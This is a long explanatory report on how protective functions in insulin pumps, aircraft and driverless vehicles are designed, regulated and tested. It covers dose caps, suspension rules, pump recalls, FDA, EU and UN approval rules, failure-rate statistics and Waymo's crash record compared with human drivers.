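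A cap on each dose protects against bad data. If the sensor reads 400 when the true value is 150, the formula gives a dose of 5.6 units, which could easily be fatal. With a cap of 1 unit, the wearer ends up at about 100. But if the false reading persists, the pump may give another unit an hour later and a third after that, so the controller also needs a limit on the total. Control-IQ limits its doses in a similar way, giving 60 per cent of the correction it calculates, at most once an hour.

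### Why suspension needs a time limit

The last layer stops the insulin. The simplest version does so when glucose falls below a set level, whatever the controller predicts. A predictive version acts earlier. *Severe Hypoglycemia* describes the rule in Medtronic's MiniMed 640G, which suspends basal insulin when two conditions hold:

glucose now < low limit + 70
glucose predicted in 30 minutes < low limit + 20

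If the low limit is 60, a reading of 115 that is falling by 1.5 a minute meets both conditions, because it will reach 70 in half an hour. The pump therefore stops while the wearer is still at a healthy level.

If a pump had to avoid any risk of low blood sugar, it could never dose, much as a driverless car that had to avoid all risk could never leave the depot. The wearer would have no insulin-induced lows but would develop ketoacidosis, often within a day. Both can kill, so avoiding lows can't take priority over avoiding ketoacidosis.

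If the wearer of an early suspending pump did not respond to the alarm, the pump stopped delivering insulin for up to two hours and then resumed its programmed rate. The two-hour cap limited the harm a false sensor reading could cause. The 2011 review of closed-loop delivery reports only mild rebound high blood sugar and minimal ketones after such pauses.

Most pauses are much shorter. *Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend Necessitates Less Carbohydrate Supplementation to Rescue Hypoglycemia* examined 52 predictive suspensions in ten people who ate nothing extra to raise their glucose. The pauses lasted 41 minutes on average, and none involved low glucose. Some were probably nuisance activations, since glucose might have levelled off without them.

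If the sensor drops out, the controller has no glucose readings to calculate doses from. According to a clearance summary reproduced by Innolitics, once the Omnipod 5 pump has gone 20 minutes without data, it delivers no more than the preset basal rate until readings return. This is a better safe state than stopping delivery, though the pump can't automatically cut off insulin if the wearer's glucose was already falling.

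### What the trials found

In 2013 Richard Bergenstal and colleagues published an in-home trial of low-glucose suspension in 247 people with type 1 diabetes who had frequent lows at night. All of them used a sensor and a pump for three months, and about half had pumps that also suspended insulin when glucose fell to a set threshold. Suspension reduced exposure to night-time lows, measured by depth and duration together, by 37.5 per cent without noticeably raising average glucose. The comparison group had four severe lows and the suspension group had none, which is encouraging, but four events are too few to be sure that suspension made the difference.

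Suspending insulin can only prevent low blood sugar. Sue Brown and colleagues tested Control-IQ, which also raises the dose, in a six-month trial published in 2019. They assigned 112 people to Control-IQ and 56 to a pump and sensor without automatic dosing. Time in range rose from 61 to 71 per cent with Control-IQ and stayed at 59 per cent without it. Control-IQ also reduced time below 70 mg/dL by about 13 minutes a day compared with the other group. One person using it developed ketoacidosis after the tubing that carries insulin into the body failed.

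Automatic dosing thus reduced both high and low blood sugar. It can do both because a fixed overnight insulin rate is often too high at some times and too low at others, and a controller can keep adjusting the rate while the wearer sleeps.

Later trials extended the result to other patients. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* summarises a 13-week trial of Control-IQ in 102 children aged two to five, in which the system added about three hours a day in range compared with standard care. Ali, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, pooled ten trials with 786 adults and found a gain of more than five hours a day.

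*Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes*, a six-month trial at 32 centres, compared older MiniMed pumps with injections, using different main measures for different groups of patients. Among people whose average glucose was high at the start, the pumps lowered HbA1c, a blood test that reflects the past two or three months, by 0.7 percentage points more than injections did. Among people with better control, the pumps reduced time with glucose below 70 mg/dL by 4.8 percentage points, or about 69 minutes a day. Some of this benefit may come from the sensor, because not everyone on injections had one. Severe lows occurred with the pumps at a rate of 1.82 per 100 patient-years, or about one event in a trial this size. Trials like these can measure time in range well but provide little evidence about rare deaths.

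Non-randomised evidence supports the same conclusion. *Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System in Asian Patients*, a small exploratory study, found that after 24 weeks patients' glucose was in range 78.8 per cent of the time and below range 1.8 per cent of the time.

Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, points out that most of these systems still need the wearer to announce meals and exercise. Food raises glucose faster than insulin under the skin can lower it, so a controller that waits for the rise gives insulin late. Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, tested a neural network that recognises meals from glucose readings. It detected 83.3 per cent of them, after 25.9 minutes on average, and 16.6 per cent of its detections were false. An undetected meal leads to a few hours of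 high glucose, but a false detection can trigger insulin for a meal the wearer did not eat. Designers therefore have good reason to make the automatic meal dose smaller than the one a person would choose.

### Pumps that stop by mistake

Since 2024, Tandem has issued recalls or corrections for at least six faults, four of which could cut off insulin the wearer needed.

The largest number of reported injuries came from a false alarm. Tandem's Mobi pump could falsely detect a blockage in its tubing and then suspend insulin until the wearer acknowledged the alarm and restarted treatment. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by 28 October 2026. A year earlier, Mobi software had wrongly detected motor failures and stopped insulin delivery. MedTech Dive reports four serious injuries by early November 2025.

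Both are erroneous activations, and neither had the time limit that applies to a low-glucose suspension. A wearer who sleeps through the alarm may go without insulin all night. Restarting automatically carries its own risk, because if the tube really is blocked, pressure can build up and release a surge of insulin when the blockage clears. People also learn to dismiss alarms after repeated false ones, as the Therac-25's operators did.

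Parts with no role in dosing can also stop a pump. In 2024 a new version of Tandem's phone app kept crashing, which drained the pump's battery until it shut down. The recall covered 85,863 devices, according to Cardiovascular Business' *FDA announces Class I recall after insulin pump software causes 224 injuries*. FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* describes another correction, for faulty wiring to the speaker that sounds the alarms.

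The other two faults were in dosing. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) describes a version of Control-IQ+, the successor to Control-IQ, that miscalculated glucose trends across gaps in sensor data. If glucose was above 255 at either end of a gap, the pump could deliver too much or too little insulin. PlainRecalls' *t:slim X2 insulin pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) describes a separate defect that could trigger an unexpected automatic correction dose.

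### US rules for dosing software

In December 2019, the FDA created a device category called the "interoperable automated glycemic controller", and Control-IQ was the first device in it. A new type of device normally starts in class III, the most strictly regulated, but the FDA put this one in class II and added special controls, which are requirements specific to the type. Later manufacturers can follow a shorter route if their controller is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

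FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) requires the manufacturer to provide clinical data that represent the intended users and the situations they will face. The label must advise against use in children except where evidence supports it. The system must keep treatment safe when a connection drops. The controller must operate safely when it receives data outside the expected bounds, and it must log its commands, alarms and malfunctions. The manufacturer must also trace every hazard to a control that it has tested in the finished design.

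"Interoperable" means the sensor, controller and pump can come from different companies, so the rules require those companies to agree in advance who will handle complaints and investigate injuries.

The controls set no maximum rate of severe lows, unlike aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. Performance must be "appropriate, as determined by FDA", and the manufacturer must describe rates of severe lows and ketoacidosis in the labelling. This lets the agency weigh fast harm against slow harm for each device, but makes it harder for outsiders to see what balance the agency accepts.

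Regulators can also review a protective function without a full dosing controller. FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026) cleared Medtronic's predictive suspension as a separate piece of software.

### Virtual patients and learned dosing

In January 2008 the FDA accepted a computer simulator from the University of Virginia and the University of Padova in place of animal tests for automatic insulin controllers. The simulator contains 300 virtual adults, adolescents and children. Each virtual patient is a set of values for equations that describe how food, glucose and insulin move through the body. Engineers can test what happens when a virtual child gets ten times the right dose, which no ethics committee would allow with a real child.

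*Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* calls the simulator "FDA-approved", but the FDA accepted it only as a substitute for animal testing, so developers still need to run trials in people. The simulator doesn't include events such as a sensor coming loose or a patient sleeping through an alarm unless an engineer adds them.

The simulator also made it practical to train dosing policies by trial and error. In the same paper, a learned policy proposes a dose, a second model forecasts the resulting glucose, and a safety gate reduces or rejects doses that could cause low blood sugar. The system cut the risk of low blood sugar by more than 60 per cent compared with other learned and predictive controllers. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test environment that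 enforces a maximum dose and an hour's gap between doses. The environment also assumes that patients follow every recommendation, although real patients do not.

Reinforcement learning has also been used with people, mainly to recommend injection doses. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) used the records of 12,981 hospital patients to build a model of how glucose responds to treatment, then trained a policy against that model. They also trained the policy to imitate doctors, which kept its doses within a reasonable range. Its doses differed from those chosen by an expert panel by an average of 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors and 0.95 for senior doctors.

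The team then tried the policy on 16 patients in hospital. Their average glucose fell from 200 to 155 mg/dL, with no severe lows. The trial had no comparison group, and people admitted with high glucose often improve under ordinary hospital care. The patient model's predictions were off by about 38 mg/dL on average, so a policy that relied on it completely could easily give the wrong dose.

A stronger trial, *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, assigned 149 adults with type 2 diabetes either to a machine-learning system that advises doctors or to senior specialists. Rodrigues and colleagues report that over five days, patients' glucose was in the target range 76.4 per cent of the time with the system and 73.6 per cent with the specialists. Doctors adopted 98.9 per cent of the system's recommendations. A pump acting alone would also have delivered the doses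 they rejected.

Rodrigues and colleagues also describe a neural network that did run a pump, in a system called AIDANET. Its developers trained the network to copy an existing controller, which shrank the software about 300-fold. In a check on past data, 99 per cent of its small doses were within 0.032 units of the original's, and none differed when glucose was below 70. Six adults then used it for a week without announcing meals, and their glucose was in range 67.7 per cent of the time. Because the network copies a controller that engineers already understand, they can compare every dose with the original's. They have no such reference for a policy that learns its own strategy, and the evidence for letting one run a pump unattended still comes mainly from simulation.

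### Agreeing on changes in advance

A learned controller can improve as more data comes in, but each significant change to a medical device normally needs a new FDA submission. Since December 2022, US law has allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan, in which they list the changes they expect to make, explain how they will test each one and assess the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission.

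For a pump, such a plan might allow yearly retraining of the meal detector. The company could release the new version only if time with glucose below 70 mg/dL did not rise for any age group in either the simulator or the recorded data. The dose cap and suspension rule should stay outside the plan so that retraining cannot weaken them.

The plan should also specify how many people get a software change first. The FDA attributed the fault in Control-IQ+'s handling of sensor gaps to a software design change. The recall covered only 85 Mobi pumps, and Tandem phoned the affected customers. The app that drained batteries was also an update, and the FDA received 224 injury reports about it within about two months of its release.

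## Showing a regulator that the occupants are protected

The FDA approves insulin controllers without setting a maximum rate of severe low blood sugar. Aviation regulators do set maximum rates for system failures, which depend on how badly a failure would hurt the people aboard. The manufacturer therefore has to list the ways an aircraft's systems could fail and work out how severe the harm from each would be.

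### Severity and probability in aviation

| Class of failure | Typical effect on the people aboard | Limit per flight hour, airliners | Limit per flight hour, smallest light aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Discomfort | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
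| Catastrophic | Deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million |

Each limit applies to one type of failure, not to the whole aircraft. The figure of one in a billion comes from old accident records. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the risk among them:

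(10⁻⁶ × 0.1) / 100 = 10⁻⁹

For small single-engine aircraft, regulators limit the probability of each catastrophic failure to one in a million per flight hour. They based this limit partly on a rate of about one fatal accident per 10,000 hours and an assumption of only 10 possible catastrophic failures. The limit is looser than the one for airliners, which also keeps safety equipment affordable. If automatic ground collision avoidance had to meet airliner standards, few owners of light aircraft would buy it.

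Airliners must also be designed so that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer believes that failure to be. This rule guards against bad estimates. Suppose two pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if one failure in 1,000 disables both pumps, perhaps because they share a pipe, the rate is one in 100 million hours, ten times the limit.

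All of this depends on classifying each failure correctly. The rules allow a single fault to cause a "major" failure, and Boeing classified an MCAS malfunction on the 737 MAX as major. If Boeing had classified it as catastrophic, the rules would not have allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor.

### Why software gets a level instead of a probability

Engineers can calculate a pump's failure rate by running a thousand pumps until some wear out. Software doesn't wear out, but a wrong line of code gives the same wrong result every time it receives the input that triggers it, so its failure rate depends on how often that input occurs. Engineers can't estimate that for a bug they haven't found, and once they find it, the sensible response is to fix it. Backup computers don't help if they all run the same code, because they all have the same bug.

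Regulators specify how carefully a company must develop the software. The standard for airborne software, DO-178C, has five levels, from A for software that could contribute to a catastrophe down to E for software with no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives and level D has 26. At levels A to C, developers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. They must also trace all code back to a requirement, so that none of it lacks a stated purpose.

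Level A also requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a function activates when the sensors agree and the flaps are up, testers need at least three cases: both conditions true, then each one false in turn.

Level A reflects a judgement about how much checking is enough. Nobody has shown that level A software fails less than once in a billion hours. The checking also does little to catch mistakes in the requirements, such as the flaw in the Qantas A330's specification.

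### Faults and shortcomings in road vehicles

ISO 26262, the standard for faults in road vehicles, likewise assigns levels of care. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (1 to 3), how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm (1 to 4), and how hard it would be for the people involved to avoid that harm (1 to 3). The standard's table is equivalent to adding the three scores. A total of 10 gives level D, the strictest; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality control.

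Removing the driver raises many of these totals. Suppose engineers rate sudden unneeded braking 2 for severity, 4 for exposure and, because a driver can usually override it, 2 for controllability. The total is 8, or level B. In a driverless shuttle nobody can override the braking, so controllability rises to 3 and the level to C. If passengers are standing, a fall could kill someone, which raises severity to 3 and the level to D.

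ISO 21448 covers harm that vehicles cause without malfunctioning. The Uber crash in Tempe is an example, since the software behaved as designed. Under the standard, developers look for situations that the system handles badly and try to reduce both known and undiscovered ones. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) connects the standard to rare situations unlike anything in a system's training data.

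A regulator can't write a checklist for situations that nobody has discovered, so vehicle regulators have moved towards the safety case, in which the manufacturer argues that the vehicle is safe and the regulator examines the argument. For a shuttle, one claim might be that routine stops do not injure standing passengers. The argument would be that the braking force stays below a certain limit and that passengers can withstand any force below it. The evidence would be brake measurements and tests with people similar to the shuttle's passengers.

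### UN Regulation No. 185

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle standards, WP.29, adopted two sets of rules for automated driving based on the same technical requirements. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains the legal difference. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each vehicle type before sale, such as EU members and Japan. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template that countries such as the United States, China and Canada can adopt in whole, in part or not at all.

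Regulation No. 185 cannot take effect before about 30 January 2027. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the regulation should enter into force in roughly one month, which is sooner than the treaty procedure allows.

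Manufacturers will have to:

1. run an audited safety management system, which covers how the company finds and handles risks from the first design to the last vehicle in service;
2. test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that the simulation is credible;
3. submit a safety case showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human;
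4. record safety-related data in the vehicle;
5. monitor the vehicles in service and report dangerous events to the authorities.

The rules contain almost no numbers for driving performance. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* quotes requirements from the draft such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". The lack of numbers leaves manufacturers free to choose their technology, but two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same car.

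Gardner (2026) notes in *UN automated driving regulation* that the duty to avoid unreasonable risk covers occupants as well as other road users. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that systems that rely on a person in the car to take over must check that the person is ready before handing over control. If nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a safe state, which the UN calls a mitigated risk condition. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European safety group proposed making the handover gradual and letting the system take back control if the car starts to respond unsafely.

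That proposal is among the working papers summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules. In another, the UK lists requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching provision for assessing them. If no assessor has to check a duty to occupants, it may not protect them much. Proposals for the official guidance, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would address some of the gaps by having manufacturers explain the root cause of any collision during testing, and test with the range of people likely to use the car, not only engineers.

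China has written its own mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the standard will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

### EU approval and the figure for deaths

The EU has approved driverless vehicles under its own rules since 2022. In a footnote to those rules, the European Commission suggests an "indicative" limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per 10 million hours, based on accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. The figure is not binding, and a manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport. The 2026 amendment left the figure unchanged.

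A limit of one in 10 million hours is a hundred times looser than aviation's one in a billion, but the aviation limit covers a single type of failure. A hundred types of failure, each at that limit, would together occur about once in 10 million hours, though any one of them could kill everyone on an airliner.

No manufacturer could prove the figure by driving before approval, because showing it with 95 per cent confidence would take about 30 million hours without a death. The EU limits most driverless types to 1,500 registrations a year, and 1,500 vehicles driving ten hours a day would need five and a half years to reach that total. Approval therefore rests mainly on simulation, audits and argument. The authority uses spot checks and tests to verify the manufacturer's documents, and the manufacturer remains responsible for safety after approval.

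The EU rules are more specific than the UN's about the people inside the vehicle. Riders must be able to make the vehicle stop and get out once it has stopped. If the design relies on remote staff, riders must be able to call them over an audio and video link, and the staff must be able to see inside the vehicle and open its powered doors. Such a link might have helped the rider whom vandals trapped in a Waymo in San Francisco, but only if someone had answered and been able to help.

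Other numbers trade the occupants' safety against that of people outside. The Commission defines how much warning a vehicle must have before it is required to avoid a collision with someone who cuts in. Its figures fit

t = v / 2β + ρ + τ/2

where v is the difference in speed, β is the assumed braking, ρ is the reaction time and τ is the time the brakes take to reach full force. For most vehicles β is 6 m/s², so at 60 km/h they must avoid the collision if they have at least 1.64 seconds. For a vehicle with standing or unbelted passengers, β is only 2.4 m/s² when another vehicle cuts in, and the time rises to 3.63 seconds. If a pedestrian or cyclist cuts in, β returns to 6 m/s². The rule thus accepts a greater chance of hitting a car to spare standing passengers a fall, but does not extend this to people on foot.

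Under the rule for safe stops, a vehicle that cannot continue its trip should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s². In platform tests by Krašna and colleagues, a harness caught most standing volunteers at 3 m/s². A shuttle could therefore stay within the limit and still throw standing passengers to the floor. Its manufacturer should set a lower limit for stops that are not urgent.

The European Commission's 2026 amendment lifts the limit of 1,500 registrations for cars that park themselves. If a manufacturer does not allow people inside during parking, the feature must work only when no person or animal is in the car. If people are allowed inside, the manufacturer must guard against foreseeable misuse by the occupants.

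### Certification by the manufacturer

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal safety standard yet covers automated driving itself. *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) observes that the risk of bad evidence is concentrated before sale under European-style approval and after sale under the American system, in the reports that the regulator receives. Waymo's recalls over school buses, floods and work zones all followed incidents on public roads.

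Sidley thinks the US will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own rules. Federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, which a safety case is not. NHTSA is instead collecting comments on voluntary guidance until at least July 2027. It has also proposed narrower rules for people in driverless cars. One would require brake warning lights to be visible from every seat, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*.

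### Where machine learning breaks the method

A trained policy does not fit the software levels. The program that runs a neural network is short and easy to trace to requirements, but no requirement can be found for setting a number to 0.037 rather than 0.038 in training. The coverage tests also lose their value, because a single test can run every line of the program and reveal almost nothing about how the network will respond to a different input.

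The proposed replacements move much of the checking to the data. Developers define the conditions in which the network will operate and show that the training data represent them. They then test the network on data not used in training, and check that it behaves the same way on the aircraft's computer as it did during development. This is reasonable but weaker than tracing code to requirements, because a data set can cover fog, night and snow separately without including all three together.

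The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed rules of this kind in November 2025. They cover systems that assist people or work in a team with them, but exclude reinforcement learning and systems that act with little human oversight. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been writing a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which was still a draft at the end of 2025. It mainly covers networks that finish training before they enter service.

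In a 2024 roadmap, the FAA said it wants to start with low-risk uses, work within existing rules where possible and rely on industry standards. It also separates systems that have finished learning from those that keep learning in service, because testers cannot check in advance how the second kind will change.

None of these texts gives a company a ready-made way to certify an autopilot that was trained by trial and error and flies passengers without a human pilot. The company would have to agree on special conditions with the regulator, or put the autopilot behind a conventional monitor that the regulator can certify by the older method.

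Road regulators are at an earlier stage. In October 2026 Japan asked the UN group to consider cars in which one AI model does everything from perception to control. It said that such a model's decisions are hard to reproduce and that the cause of a crash is hard to find. The Netherlands proposed auditing how companies manage their data, training and changes, which would avoid separate approval for each model update. That would speed up safety fixes, but retraining can have side effects, so an audit should at least require the company to repeat its occupant-safety tests for every update.

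### Two objections

The first objection is that people who write a safety case already know what it must conclude. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case's writers had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified. Nancy Leveson, co-author of the Therac-25 investigation, has argued that safety engineers should try to show that a system is dangerous, since people looking for proof of safety tend to find it.

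Defenders of safety cases reply that a good one includes the strongest doubts about each claim and the evidence that answers them, and that detailed rules do not prevent wishful thinking either, as the classification of MCAS showed. Both replies are fair, but the first depends on someone who gains nothing from approval having enough time and access to look for doubts. Monitoring in service also helps because it can prove a claim wrong, but only after people have been exposed to the risk.

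The second objection is that any fleet-wide rate can hide harm to particular people. Suppose that, over some distance, replacing human drivers with a driverless fleet would cut total deaths from 100 to 50 but raise deaths among wheelchair users from five to ten. A regulator could not see this from the Commission's figure of 10⁻⁷, or even tell how many of the dead were inside the vehicles.

A regulator can check that small groups are protected without waiting for deaths, which it might consider too rare to measure. For example, it can require tests of whether a wheelchair stays in place during an emergency stop. If it is worried that delaying the fleet would lead to 50 more deaths, it can approve the rest of the service while the company fixes the problem. A UN working group on crash protection is taking a similar approach. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the group wants vehicles to protect people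 of different heights, weights, shapes and seating positions, and that it has found gaps in current UN rules on neck injuries and sudden rotation of the head.

### What an assessor should ask

1. Who will be aboard, and which of them did the tests leave out?
2. What is the worst thing the protective function could do to an occupant who was in no danger? Can one sensor, or one error in a shared specification, cause it?
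3. Which severity ratings assume that a person will respond correctly? How many seconds do they allow, and did ordinary users manage it without warning?
4. How many deaths and serious injuries does the applicant expect per hour, and how do they divide between occupants, people outside and the groups most at risk?
5. How much of the evidence comes from simulation, and how often did the simulation predict the results of real tests that its developers had not seen?
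6. Who tried to prove the safety case wrong, who paid them, and what did the company change as a result?
7. Which parts learned their behaviour from data? What happens in conditions that the data did not cover, and which separate part limits the harm?
8. How can a rider stop the vehicle, reach a person and get out, including a rider who cannot see, hear or walk?
9. Which events in service would make the company withdraw the vehicles, and who can order it without the approval of the people responsible for revenue?

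## Testing whether the priority holds

A safety case needs evidence that serious accidents will be rare, and the most obvious evidence is a long record without any. If accidents happen independently at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). That chance falls to 5 per cent when

λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After n hours without an accident, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3/n accidents per hour, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

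This gives 3 billion hours for aviation's limit and 30 million for the EU's indicative figure. A fleet of 3,000 cars running 20 hours a day would need 500 days to drive 30 million hours. If one person died during the test, the required total would rise to about 47 million hours.

The record also applies only to the software that produced it. *Certified Control* (2021) gives 275 million miles as the distance needed to show that driverless cars have a lower death rate than human drivers, and says that any change to the code invalidates the evidence. That is too strict for a minor update, but engineers have to judge how much of the old evidence still applies. Miles also differ in difficulty, and a company can easily accumulate them on empty roads, as *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) points out.

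Other evidence can shorten the test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) combines road miles with the confidence that engineers already have from design reviews and simulation. Suppose they have confidence θ that the death rate is no higher than a goal ε, and want to be 95 per cent sure that it is below a looser limit p. In the least favourable case, they need

n = ln[19(1 − θ) / θ] / (p − ε)

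hours without a death. If p is one in 10 million, ε is one in 100 million and θ is 90 per cent, n is about 8 million hours. If θ is only 50 per cent, n is about 33 million. The answer depends heavily on θ, which usually comes from people who want the car approved.

### Finding rare failures sooner

Simulation can make rare events common. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van on one trip in 100,000. Engineers can make it happen on one simulated trip in 10, and then count each resulting crash as only 1/10,000 of a crash to correct for the difference. If 100,000 simulated trips produce 50 such crashes, the estimated risk is

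50 × (1/10,000) / 100,000 = 5 in 100 million trips

An ordinary simulation would need 20 million trips to produce one such crash on average. If pedestrians step out ten times as often as the engineers assumed, the true risk is ten times the estimate. The method also misses events that nobody thought to include, and simulated pedestrians may not react to a car as real ones do. The European Union requires manufacturers to document how well their simulations reproduce real results, and does not allow approval based on simulation alone.

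In fault injection, testers break something on purpose, for example by freezing a sensor reading, covering a camera or cutting the link to remote staff, and check that the system still protects people. The number of combinations makes this difficult. With 200 possible faults, 50 situations and 10 moments at which each fault could begin, there are 100,000 tests. Testing every pair of faults takes about 10 million. Timing also matters, because a test with a single false spike would not have found the flaw in the Qantas A330's computers.

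On a track, testers can provoke a conflict without endangering anyone. The EU's tests include a dummy pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h and a cyclist crossing at 15 km/h. A car could pass these by braking hard for everything, so the EU also tests for unnecessary hard braking. The car approaches something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch, at up to its maximum speed, and its braking demand must not exceed 5 m/s².

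That limit protects belted riders reasonably well. It is too high for a shuttle with standing passengers, since most of Krašna and colleagues' volunteers fell into the harness at 3 m/s². Track tests also involve few repetitions. A car that passes 20 runs out of 20 could still have a true failure rate as high as 14 per cent.

The choice of dummy also affects the result. For cars that park themselves, the European Commission bases several tests on the "smallest relevant object", which the manufacturer specifies. It is defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to, so a car that cannot detect a crawling toddler might pass with a larger dummy unless the approval authority insists on a smaller one.

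In shadow running, new software receives live sensor data while a person or an older version drives. Engineers compare its commands with what happened. This is a good way to count nuisance activations, such as braking for a plastic bag, because the vehicle doesn't carry out the commands and so riders aren't hurt. It is less informative once the software's commands diverge from the actual driving. If the new software would have changed lanes, for example, nobody knows how nearby drivers would have responded.

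Companies can first release the software to a small part of the fleet. A hundred cars driving 10 hours a day for 30 days cover 30,000 hours. If nobody is seriously hurt, the rule of three shows only, with about 95% confidence, that the rate of serious injuries is below one in 10,000 hours. A staged release can catch a common fault before it reaches every rider, but it will probably miss a rare one.

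### How robotaxis compare with human drivers

Waymo has by far the most evidence of any American robotaxi company. Its latest comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
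| Airbag fires in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals are rough calculations that treat the human rate as exact.

The human figures come from police reports in the same areas. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because about 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent.

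*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), checked Waymo's record by another method. Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial bumps to the federal government, while human drivers often report nothing. The researchers therefore read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22 per cent.

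On that basis, driverless Waymos had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers (95 per cent interval 60 to 75). Their injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower. These results agree with Waymo's own figures, which is reassuring, although Waymo also supplied the mileage for this study.

The results are less certain for particular groups. Teoh and colleagues found three crashes with cyclists. That rate is 19 per cent higher than for human drivers, but the interval runs from 62 per cent lower to 269 per cent higher. Waymo's larger data set shows 86 per cent fewer crashes that injure cyclists.

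Nobody can make the same comparison for the other American companies, whose crash rates are unknown because they have to report crashes but not miles, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues caution that beating it does not in itself make a car safe.

### Fatal crashes

At least three fatal crashes have involved driverless Waymos, and all three cars were empty.

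In January 2025, a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including a Waymo waiting at a red light, and a 27-year-old man died, according to Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker*. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo in Tempe, Arizona. Another car then hit the motorcyclist and drove off. Waymo said its car was turning right and yielding to a pedestrian, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025).

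The third crash happened in Dallas in August 2026, CBS News reported in *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). A car struck a man and threw him into the path of a Waymo in the opposite lane. Alvarez (2026) writes in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* that the Waymo had been travelling at about 24 mph and slowed before it hit him. Police said nobody was at fault.

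Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths, and a rough calculation supports this. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in about 222 billion miles. At that rate, Waymo's 271 million miles would have produced about six fatal crashes. Two of the three fatal crashes happened within those miles. If Waymo's cars were as dangerous as human drivers, there would be a 6 per cent chance of two or fewer. The true difference could be large, but deaths alone do not yet establish it.

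### Harm to riders

None of these figures separates harm to riders from harm to other people. Waymo classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved. It chose this measure to avoid focusing too much on its own occupants, and the federal reports do not give the number of people hurt.

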